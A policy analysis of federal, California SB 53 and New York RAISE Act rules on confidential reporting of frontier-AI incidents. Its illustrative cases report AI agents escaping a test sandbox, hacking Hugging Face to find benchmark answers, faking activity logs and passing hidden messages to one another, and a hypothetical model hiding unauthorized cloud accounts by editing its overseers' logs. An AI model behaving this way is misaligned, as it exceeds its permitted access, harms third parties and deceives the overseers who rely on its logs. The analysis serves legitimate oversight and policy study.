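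In August, Semafor reported that the White House had discussed its testing framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and did not plan to make the details public. The White House was asking developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. Critics in the AI safety community objected to the secrecy, which gives outsiders little reason to trust the government's judgment. Semafor explained their complaint by noting that the United States has no secret methods for approving drugs and no secret tests for car safety.

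The article's author then defended the secrecy. He thought there was not yet much to hide, because nobody can certify a model as safe and companies know far more about AI safety than officials do. He thought the tests were mainly useful for giving the government early warning of what is coming, which could help with offensive and defensive cyber operations that a government would want to keep private anyway.

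This is a reasonable case for hiding the test questions and results, since a published list of the attacks a model can carry out would help attackers, but it is a weak case for hiding the rules about the results. Attackers would learn nothing useful if the White House published which offices receive the results, whether those offices may use them in an investigation, and when they must delete them. If there is so little to hide, keeping the rules secret reduces trust in the government for little benefit.

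Access to test results may already have widened without any new law. The Commerce Department's AI testing center evaluates models that companies submit voluntarily. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) quoted two unnamed former officials who said staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely models performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Some critics feared the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the President might bring the center more prominence and money. If the former officials are right, the White House could see test results from companies that had agreed only to share their models with technical staff at Commerce.

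### The October demand

On October 4, 2026, Trump established the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The group had 120 days, until early February 2027, to submit recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026).

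The Force made its first demand within days, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had filed visa applications and sent a false tip to the police. It told developers to report and remedy incidents involving their models. It described this as a national security duty, not a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays reporting by Axios. That article mentions no penalties or mechanism for checking compliance. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But MeriTalk reported that the Force was still considering mandatory reporting requirements when Clayton discussed the matter on television on October 17.

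At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the Force put Emil Michael in charge of designing the channel. Michael is the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, the Pentagon's senior technology official. The next day three agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents: the NSA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks.

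As Hoefer describes it, the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. The definition excludes misbehavior caused by an attacker tricking the agent. The visa applications would probably meet this definition but probably not New York's. The guidance also asks companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did and analyze the root cause, and it offers channels for sending the three agencies information about incidents and near misses. A company that did all this would create records that could be used against it in court.

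It had little information about who would read such a document. CISA co-wrote the guidance, but Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) had found no sign of the agency in the new task force. Enforcement officials did have ties to the Force. Scott Kupor, a vice chair, said it would coordinate with the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission to apply existing civil and criminal law to developers, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reported that the Justice Department created its own unit in November to work with the Force. The FTC chairman is a member of the Force.

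At a meeting on November 12, officials urged agencies to limit legal liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, possibly longer, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays Bloomberg. An unnamed official said that older standards for regulatory action might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing important information. Bloomberg interpreted this as an effort to get AI companies to report incidents, and called it a shift from October's threats.

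Other accounts describe a different beneficiary. Geller wrote in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that the Force was discouraging enforcement against companies whose defenses an AI attack had overwhelmed. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* described options to help operators of critical infrastructure come forward without fear of legal consequences. Under this version, a bank that an AI agent broke into gets relief, but the agent's developer, which knows why the agent did it, may get none.

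CNA also reported that Michael had described progress on national standards for developers' incident reports. The next announcement, on December 3, was not about incident reporting. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies had agreed, under a voluntary accord with the White House, to have an external auditor and an internal monitoring team by December 31 and minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. On November 30, Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report.

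As of early December, the demand had no published form and no deadline beyond "immediately". Officials had not said publicly who could read a report, whether an enforcement agency could use it, or what would happen to a company that did not report.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

A bill from June 2026 would answer some of these questions. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican representative from Texas, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which would have developers report to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary would have 180 days to decide which models and developers it covers, using capability or other thresholds. A covered developer would have to report when:

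- a model tries to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access;
- someone steals a model's weights or makes a credible attempt to, or the model itself tries to copy them out;
- a model has capabilities that could materially help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- a model shows, unprompted, that it can greatly speed up AI research, with serious implications for security;
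- one of these events nearly happened and only luck prevented it.

The Secretary could add more items by regulation. The first item excludes behavior that appears only in a test designed to provoke it, unless the test indicates how the model behaves in use.

The last item is narrower than the federal guidance's idea of a near miss, because developers wouldn't have to report events that their own safeguards stopped. Commerce would learn about failures and events avoided by luck, but seldom about safeguards that worked. The item on capabilities is broader, because it would bring in reports about what a model can do even when nothing has gone wrong. Some of these reports would themselves be dangerous.

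A developer would have seven days to report an event after it knows or reasonably believes that the event has occurred. The Secretary could set a shorter period, and would have to require faster reports where there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The deadline would not speed up detection, so in the case of the false tip to the Philadelphia police, the seven days would have started about two months after the event.

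Within 48 hours of receiving a report of an imminent or ongoing risk, the Secretary would have to inform ten members of Congress: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the chairs of six committees, including the two intelligence committees. For other reports, the limit would be 30 days. The bill would require the Secretary to inform them "of" the report, which may mean a phone call or a copy of the whole document.

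The protections are far more detailed than section 705(d):

- Reports are exempt from FOIA and from state and local public-records laws.
- Filing does not waive trade-secret protection or the privilege that covers a company's dealings with its lawyers.
- Nobody may use a report as evidence, or obtain it through discovery (the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over documents), in a case against the developer that filed it.
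- No federal, state or local government may use the information to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action against it.

Commerce would also have 180 days to write procedures against unauthorized disclosure.

The Secretary may share reports with other agencies "where appropriate", including intelligence and law enforcement agencies. The limits on how the information may be used also bind each agency that receives it. Neither the 2024 proposal nor the October demand had a purpose limit. Moran's press release, carried by Capitol Releases, presents this sharing as one of the bill's features.

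The limits have gaps. They protect only the developer that filed, so a prosecutor could use the report against a customer, a cloud company or perhaps an employee. The protection from discovery covers material that the developer created solely to prepare the report, so an engineer's notes from the night of the incident, written to fix the problem, would stay open to a plaintiff. The limits follow a report to any "agency" that receives it, but the bill takes its definition of that word from administrative law, which excludes Congress. Ten members of Congress would therefore learn about reports without clearly taking on the same duties of confidentiality.

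The largest gap in the limits on use is an exception that would let agencies use a report "to respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety. A safety agency that relied on a developer's report to order a model withdrawn would say it was preventing a risk, and the developer would say it was being regulated on the basis of its own report. An export-control officer could make a similar argument about chips, but a tax inspector could not, so the bill does block the more remote secondary uses. Agencies could also punish the reported conduct if they proved it from independent sources, and could use the report to enforce the reporting duty itself. Violating that duty carries penalties of up to $2 million, with each day counting as a new offense, so a report ten days late could cost up to $20 million.

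The bill sets no retention limit and does not require a log of who opened a report or an audit of how agencies used it. A developer that suspected an agency had built a case from its filing would have to prove the connection without access records.

### Status and rivals

The bill has made little progress. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) recorded one sponsor and a referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on June 25. In late August, PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* still listed it as introduced. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

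Its main rival is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, it would require incident reports within 72 hours and create the first federal registry of large frontier developers. The registry would be public, and Commerce would also learn who ultimately owns the companies. Companies would have to report three of the four kinds of incident even if no harm had occurred. Transformer reported in June, in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, that an earlier draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan would also have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. If enacted, a clause like that might replace the California and New York filings with a federal file under different confidentiality rules.

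A third bill, the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, would have NIST run a voluntary program for reporting AI flaws and help build a national database of them.

After the November elections, Wiblin wrote in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that there were signs of support in both parties for mandatory reporting of incidents to Congress, perhaps enough to override a veto, which takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. He expected a strong standalone AI law to remain hard to pass. Confidentiality would be hardest to settle for reports to Congress, because FOIA and most of the rules that bind agencies do not apply there.

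### Would a statute protect filers better?

We can test with a single case the common assumption that a company has weaker protection when it reports because an official told it to than when it reports under a statute. Suppose a developer finds that an agent it was testing logged in to another firm's server and copied files. An engineer writes three candid pages on which safeguard failed and who had noticed early signs. The company might send those pages to the Super Intelligence Force on request, might have included them in a 2024 answer to the Bureau, or might file them under Moran's bill.

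| | Sent to the Force | Answer under section 705 | Report under Moran's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a journalist obtain it? | Not if it counts as confidential business information and the agency withholds it | Not unless the President makes the national-defense finding | No |
| Can the FTC use it against the developer? | No specific rule prevents this | No limit on use, but the FTC may not be entitled to receive it | Only to address a risk to security or public safety |
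| Can the injured firm's lawyers demand it from the developer? | Probably | Probably | No |
| What can happen to an official who leaks it? | Prosecution under the Trade Secrets Act, if it covers the contents | The same, plus the Act's own penalty | The same as for the Force |
| Is there a deletion date or access log? | None announced | None in the clause | None |

The difference is greatest in the lawsuit. The Force can promise that its own members will hold back, but neither it nor any agency can promise that for the injured firm or a state attorney general. The 12-month relief of November is advice to federal agencies, and they could ignore it. Only legislation could reliably keep the three pages out of a civil case in every court. One objection to such legislation is that the injured firm did nothing wrong, and the three pages may be its best evidence of what happened. *Now is Not the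 Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, makes a related objection to a Senate proposal that would shield major technology firms.

Statutory protection also lasts longer. Trump ended the 2023 reporting program on his first day in office, but section 705(d) continued to protect the answers companies had already given. A promise made only in the executive order would have ended with the order. Statutes can lapse too. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December 2026, according to CNA's November report.

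But the middle column of the table weakens the general claim. Section 705(d) is a statute with criminal penalties, yet the government can use a filing made under it for other purposes almost as freely as it can use an email to the Force. Filers are protected by limits on use, which a statute may or may not contain. The gap between the two in protection from public access is smaller than it looks, because the Force could give a written assurance of privacy, which would strengthen the company's case under FOIA's exemption for business information. It remains unclear whether an account of an agent's misbehavior counts as commercial information.

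A company may also prefer the informal channel because it can disclose less there. Under Moran's bill, the developer would have to describe the causes of the incident as far as it knew them, and Commerce could subpoena the rest. Without a statutory duty, the developer's lawyers can cut the three pages to a paragraph. That freedom protects the company better than many confidentiality clauses would, which gives the government a good reason to want a statute. If the threats made in October lead to prosecutions under existing law, companies will have even more reason to keep their reports short.

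The Force could improve its position without waiting for Congress. Michael could design the channel so that only named offices may read a report, no one may use it against the company that filed it, and it must be deleted by a set date. A company would then have to judge how long these protections would last, because the same president or a new one could withdraw them in a day.

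## California: confidential filings with the Office of Emergency Services

Since January 2026, developers in California have had to report serious incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to fires, earthquakes and other disasters. The requirement comes from the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). Governor Newsom's office (2025) presented the act as building on the report by Bommasani and colleagues. Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint* gives that report's central idea as "trust but verify".

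Two sections of the Business and Professions Code govern the filings. Section 22757.12 covers the documents developers publish and the risk summaries they submit confidentially. Section 22757.13 covers incident reports and what officials may do with them.

### From discovery to filing

Suppose a large company uses one of its frontier models to write software for its own staff. On March 2 an engineer finds that the model had opened accounts with an outside cloud service and has been hiding this by editing the activity logs its overseers read. Nobody had set up a test to provoke this, and it caused no injuries.

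The company must first decide whether this is a critical safety incident. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that the fourth, deception of the developer, determines whether an event that has not yet caused harm is reportable. It applies only if the model deceived its developer "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The company's lawyers could argue that a few hidden cloud accounts are a long way from fifty deaths or $1 billion in damage, or that a model able to fool its overseers has the skill that would make a catastrophe possible. If they choose the first argument, the Office receives no report, because a developer that decides not to file does not have to tell anyone.

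If they prefer the second, the company must report by March 17, "within 15 days of discovering the critical safety incident". An analysis for the California Assembly described the deadline as 15 days from the incident, but the enacted wording gives a company more time when it discovers an incident months later. It is less clear whether "discovering" means the day the engineer saw the altered logs or the day the lawyers decided that they mattered. A cautious company would count from the earlier day.

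If the company discovers that the incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", it must tell "an authority" suited to the incident, such as a police force, within 24 hours. That authority need not be the Office. The 15-day duty is "subject to" this one, and it is unclear from the wording whether the company must still file with the Office afterwards.

The report has the same four fields as New York's form, and two or three sentences would fill them. A company that learns more "may" amend the report but does not have to. The Office must review what developers send, but neither section gives it the power to demand documents. Moran's bill would give the Commerce Department that power.

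A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers, with revenue of $500 million or less, must also report incidents, but they are not named in the penalty clause.

### The summaries of internal risk

Large frontier developers must also send the Office "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their models. The summaries are due every three months by default, but a company may set "another reasonable schedule" by telling the Office in writing. The Act does not define "reasonable".

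It also doesn't list what a summary must contain. By contrast, a large developer that releases a model to customers must publish summaries of its risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. The company in the example could send the Office one page stating that it had assessed its coding model and judged the risk acceptable, without mentioning the altered logs.

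Two rules restrain a company that wants to send very little. Its published framework must describe how it assesses the risks of internal use, including models that get around oversight, and it can face a penalty for not following that framework. It also may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. An official would need to know about the altered logs to see that the page was misleading.

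### Who may read a filing

The Office must take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to "only personnel with a specific need to know the information". This duty applies only to "any reports related to internal use of frontier models". Those include the quarterly summaries and probably also an incident report whose fourth field ties the event to internal use, like the one in the example. The duty does not cover a report about a chatbot on sale to the public. The Act does not define "personnel", so it's uncertain whether a lawyer at another agency could qualify.

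The attorney general or the Office "may transmit" incident reports, and reports from employees who raise safety concerns, to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". The word "appropriate" limits only the state agencies, so a report sent to the federal government could go to a cybersecurity agency, a prosecutor or the White House. The provision does not mention the quarterly summaries, whereas New York's office may share the summaries it receives. A company could argue that this omission, together with the need-to-know duty, bars the Office from sharing the company's summaries, although the law does not expressly forbid it.

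When officials transmit a report, they "shall strongly consider" risks related to trade secrets, public safety, national security or the developer's cybersecurity. The listed risks do not include the chance that a recipient will use the report against the company that filed it. Officials may send the report despite the risks, and they do not have to remove sensitive details, record their reasons or tell the developer. The drafters used firmer wording for the Office's annual report, which "shall not include" information that would compromise trade secrets or security.

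All these filings are exempt from the California Public Records Act, the state's freedom-of-information law. The Legislature justified the exemption by saying that public disclosure could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. This reasoning applies only to disclosure to the public, which may be why the Act requiring the filings puts so few limits on who in government may read them.

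| Filing | Need-to-know duty | Officials may pass it on | Exempt from state public-records law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report about a product on sale | No | Yes | Yes |
| Incident report tied to internal use | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Quarterly summary of internal risk | Yes | Not on the list | Yes |
| 24-hour notice to the police | No | Unclear | Not clearly |

The exemption covers incident reports "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services". A notice to the police would be exempt only under another provision, such as the one for police investigations.

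The exemption also does not apply outside California. If the Office sends the March report to a federal agency, FOIA governs requests for that copy, and FOIA's exemption for business information may not cover an account of a model's misbehavior. California legislators handle records requests under a separate statute.

### What the text does not contain

Neither section limits the purposes for which officials may use a filing. An official who properly holds an incident report may use it for an export-control referral, a tax question or a consumer-protection case. The Act also does not list the tasks that create a need to know.

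Nothing bars officials from using a report in enforcement. If a company admits in its March report that nobody carried out the weekly log reviews promised in its published framework, the Office may forward the report to the attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for the failure to follow the framework. The Act's duties are also cumulative with those under other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". A filing therefore doesn't give a company the kind of safe harbor that some aviation and cyber regimes offer. The reason is that only the attorney general can sue for the Act's civil penalties, and he would struggle to do so if he could not use the documents the Act produces. This supports using reports to enforce SB 53, but it is a weaker reason for using them to enforce unrelated laws.

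The Act also sets no date by which the Office must delete a filing, so the state's general records rules apply. The five-year retention rule applies only to developers, and only to text they redact from documents they publish. A company may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original text for five years. The rule would not require the company to keep the altered logs from March, which an investigator would most want to see.

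The Act does not require the Office to log who opens a filing, and it does not require anyone to audit access. The Office could choose to log requests as one of its "necessary precautions".

Two clauses could keep reports out of the Office altogether. The Office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, which need not require any report to California. Federal confidentiality rules would then govern the filing. Because guidance counts, a voluntary federal standard could become binding on a developer that chose it, since failing to meet it would violate the state Act. The October guidance from the NSA, NIST and CISA seems an unlikely candidate, because its reporting channels are voluntary and California requires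 reports within 15 days.

Under the other clause, the Act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. A secrecy term in a Pentagon contract might therefore stop a company from reporting an incident to the Office of Emergency Services.

### The Hugging Face attack

The Act's first serious test came in July 2026. OpenAI was running AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, through ExploitGym, a benchmark of their ability to find and exploit software flaws. The agents escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13 and believed the agents were looking for the benchmark's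 solutions. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed linked to such benchmarks.

OpenAI did not have to report any of this to the state. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office, told legislators at a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local). A spokesperson for the Office later said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

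For three of the four kinds of incident, Snow was clearly right. Nobody stole a model's weights, and OpenAI lost control of its agents without anyone dying or being hurt. An autonomous cyberattack is one of the events that can make a risk "catastrophic", but five datasets are nowhere near $1 billion in damage. (A fall in a company's share price would not count towards that sum.)

Whether the deception clause applies is a closer question. According to Mission Local, independent investigators at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. That sounds like deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring. The clause excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", and a company could hardly say that ExploitGym, which tests hacking skill, was designed to elicit forged logs. The dispute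 would then be about whether the deception showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Officials could reasonably answer no, since the target was a set of test answers, or yes, because some 700 agents had joined an unsupervised attack on another company. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI itself called the episode a "warning shot".

People had noticed the weakness before July. When the bill passed, the San Francisco Public Press article *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* discussed it under the heading "Hacking of code: no harm, no need to report". Three months before the attack, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) explained that a developer may see its model help with a weapon, or see its weights taken, and never learn what happened next. The paper proposes escalating before harm occurs if there is little time to intervene,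 severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its result. It quotes SB 53's definition from the whistleblower chapter, which also counts a theft of weights that damages property. The definition that governs filings omits property damage, so the threshold for filing is higher than the paper suggests.

In August OpenAI asked California to widen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models still in training or evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This would have covered the Hugging Face incident. It probably would not have covered an episode on September 20, when, according to the state, an agent escaped during a training run and used an outside chatbot. That agent defeated OpenAI's own controls,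 and nothing reported suggests that it took confidential data.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, learned far more by investigating. He subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, and he sued on November 16. The state says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By then, the complaint alleges, the company had publicly reported 27 such incidents. No court has tested these claims, and the figure of 80 is not a count of successful attacks. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), an NPR story, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's statement that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified.

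According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit rests on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both much older than SB 53. Bonta is seeking an injunction and $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum penalty for a single unfiled report under SB 53. A court could count differently, and the injunction would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

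KPBS reports that the state drew partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. Other developers have probably noticed, and nothing in SB 53 would stop Bonta from using a confidential filing in the same way. This makes the earlier worry about candor concrete and weakens the claim that confidentiality alone will persuade companies to file, since the reader they have most reason to fear is already in the government.

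### How the Office handles what it receives

Cal OES's public page on the filing portal, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, states that developers and members of the public can "confidentially submit" incident reports, and that developers can submit their internal-risk summaries. This use of "confidentially" is broader than the Act's, which applies the word only to the summaries. The page repeats the rule on quarterly summaries and refers readers to the bill for the rest. It does not explain who reads a filing or how quickly, when the Office forwards filings, or how long it keeps them, and it gives no count of filings.

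*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats triage (deciding which incident information needs attention first, and from whom) as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It also urges the state to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents and to build up its capacity to evaluate models. Some of the report's writers have close ties to the law. Scott Singer, the lead writer, also worked on the 2025 California report. Co-author Michael Chen has since joined the Office, and another co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic, which files under the Act.

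When the Office triages a report, it may also have to decide who else can see it, because assessing the report may require outside expertise. Under the Act, staff must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public, and the internal-use field marks the reports that need tighter handling. The Office could publish a procedure covering the rest, including which agencies get which kinds of report, what staff remove first, and who approves a transfer. This wouldn't require new legislation, and companies would know who could read their reports before writing them.

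From January 1, 2027, the Office must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for reports from employees. The Office's first report may show whether there is much to triage, though it need not cover the quarterly summaries or unreviewed tips from the public. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing of the committee she chairs that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the first report includes no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether none occurred, companies judged that theirs didn't qualify, or a company broke the law by not reporting one.

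### Trust without much verification

Critics say the Act relies mostly on trust. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, told Mission Local he believed it would have covered the July attack. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, argued that mandatory audits could have been under way by now.

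The investigation of the attack gives them a good example. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, could examine what happened only because OpenAI gave them access. OpenAI limited them to activity from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular behavior in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked. An auditor with legal powers would not have had to accept those terms.

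Newsom's spokesperson replied that critics were overlooking SB 53 itself, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The Act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The definition that let the July attack go unreported, that of a critical safety incident, is not on the department's list, so the Legislature would have to take it up on its own initiative.

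A better defense of the Act is that in 2025 nobody knew which rules would work. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) described it as a flexible framework whose requirements companies can fill in as they settle on good practices. A year later, *Trust but Verify* argued similarly that acting too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed, so a law that produces evidence is a sensible first step. I think this is a good reason to start with reporting, but it depends on the reports arriving. On the one large incident so far, the state's evidence came from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures, outside researchers and a subpoena.

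In September, Wiener and the lawmakers behind New York's and Illinois's AI safety laws called on the leading companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development and have third parties verify it, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

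## New York: a registration portal and reports that can be passed on

New York's legislature passed its frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes with lawmakers. On March 27, 2026, she signed an amendment containing those changes. It repealed the original text and replaced it with one much closer to California's frontier AI law, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

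New York's filings go to the Department of Financial Services, while California's go to emergency managers. The department supervises banks and insurers and has been a leading regulator of cybersecurity for almost a decade, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Its new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) runs the portal that opened on November 10. Large developers must register there by January 1, 2027, when the law takes effect. From then on, the office will also receive incident reports, including from members of the public.

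### What a company registers

Under Section 1428, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model wholly or partly in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. The statement lists names, offices, contacts and certain owners.

Private companies must disclose much more about their ownership than listed ones. A private company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who has held such a stake in the past five years. If the company or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it has to name only owners of 50% or more, so an AI lab inside a listed technology group would name little more than its parent. Officials who screen foreign investment would find the private companies' lists useful, and the Act doesn't prevent the office from sharing them.

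A company must renew its statement every two years, when ownership of the model changes, or when anything in the statement changes materially. A private company that raises money often would probably have to renew whenever a new investor takes more than 5%, so the registry could become a fairly current record of who is buying into the leading labs.

The department divides the cost of running the office among the registered companies "in pro rata shares". The Act doesn't specify whether these are equal shares or shares based on revenue. If they are based on revenue, the bills would roughly show the companies' relative size.

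A company that doesn't file, or doesn't correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, under 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The attorney general might be able to ask for more, because she can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to transmit a required document and up to $3 million for each later one. Infobae reported that a spokesperson gave no details of how the state would pursue companies that don't register.

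It's unclear whether the public list of registrants will show anything besides their names. The Act keeps contact details off the list, which would be unnecessary if the drafters expected it to show only names. The office could therefore reasonably conclude that it may also publish who owns each registrant, though the drafters may have excluded contact details only as a precaution.

### Seventy-two hours

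New York's incident-reporting rules specify when the deadline starts to run, which California left open. A developer has 72 hours from when it decides that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. Waiting for a legal opinion doesn't pause the 72 hours. In the earlier example of the coding model with hidden cloud accounts, an engineer found the altered logs on March 2. If the logs are enough to support that belief, the report is due on March 5.

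The company could still argue that one engineer's knowledge isn't yet the company's knowledge, or that the event doesn't meet the definition, which is the same as California's. New York also has the same 24-hour alert as California for imminent danger to people. According to Infobae's description of DIGIT's website, that alert doesn't replace the 72-hour report to the state.

Developers must submit their quarterly summaries of risk from internal use within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review's account of the department's guidance, so the summary for January to March 2027 would be due on April 30. A developer can follow a different schedule only if the office agrees, whereas in California the developer only has to tell the state.

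### Who may read the reports

New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the text of section 1422, requires the office to take "all reasonable precautions" to limit reports about internal use to "personnel authorized to know the information". A New York official needs only permission to see these reports, whereas California's need-to-know rule requires the official to have a task that calls for the report. The office can grant that permission itself, and the Act gives it no criteria for doing so.

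The power to share reports could matter soon because the state has set up a center at Binghamton University, a state university, to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. The center's researchers would understand a report on a deceptive model better than most bank supervisors would. The office could probably authorize them to read one, or send it to the university as another governmental entity. The center has $55 million in donations and capital, so a developer would want to know who the donors are before the center sees its reports.

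Onward sharing is easier in New York than in California on almost every point.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who may receive incident reports | The Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies | Any "other governmental entities" |
| May officials pass on quarterly summaries? | Summaries are not on the list | Yes |
| Risks to trade secrets and security | Officials "shall strongly consider" them | The office "may consider" them |
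| Sending reports to the attorney general | Optional | The office "shall consider" it |

The Act doesn't define "governmental entities" or limit them to New York, so the phrase plausibly covers other states and even foreign governments. It lists factors for the office to weigh, such as the severity of the incident, continuing risks and the need to coordinate, but none concerns whether the recipient can keep the report safe.

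The wording that lets the office consider risks to trade secrets adds almost nothing, because the office could consider them anyway and is free to ignore them. But it must consider sending each report to the attorney general, who announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17.

In practice the two states may differ less than this suggests. Neither has to tell a developer when it passes on the developer's report, and a developer that doesn't know about the transfer can't ask a court to review it. The difference would matter mainly inside the government office, where a California state lawyer can cite a legal duty when a colleague wants to forward a report quickly.

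### Two gaps in the exemption

Section 1422(6) exempts two kinds of document from New York's Freedom of Information Law (article 6 of the Public Officers Law): incident reports submitted under section 1422, and "a report of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use" under section 1421. But section 1421 deals with what developers publish, and the duty to send the confidential quarterly summaries is in section 1422.

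Read literally, the second exemption therefore covers a report that nobody has to file, but it is better read as covering the quarterly summaries. Section 1421 requires each large developer's framework to describe how it assesses the risks of internal use, so a company makes those assessments under section 1421, and the quarterly summary reports them. A court would have good reason to accept this reading, because the clause would otherwise have no effect and because section 1422 also requires the office to set up a way to submit summaries "confidentially". But New York courts read exemptions from the records law narrowly and make the agency justify each one. The office would probably win a lawsuit over the summaries, though a corrected cross-reference would have avoided the suit.

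The literal reading has an odd result. A different clause exempts any report that the office sends to another governmental entity. If "report" there includes a summary, a summary in DIGIT's own files would lack a clear exemption until the office sent it to another governmental entity.

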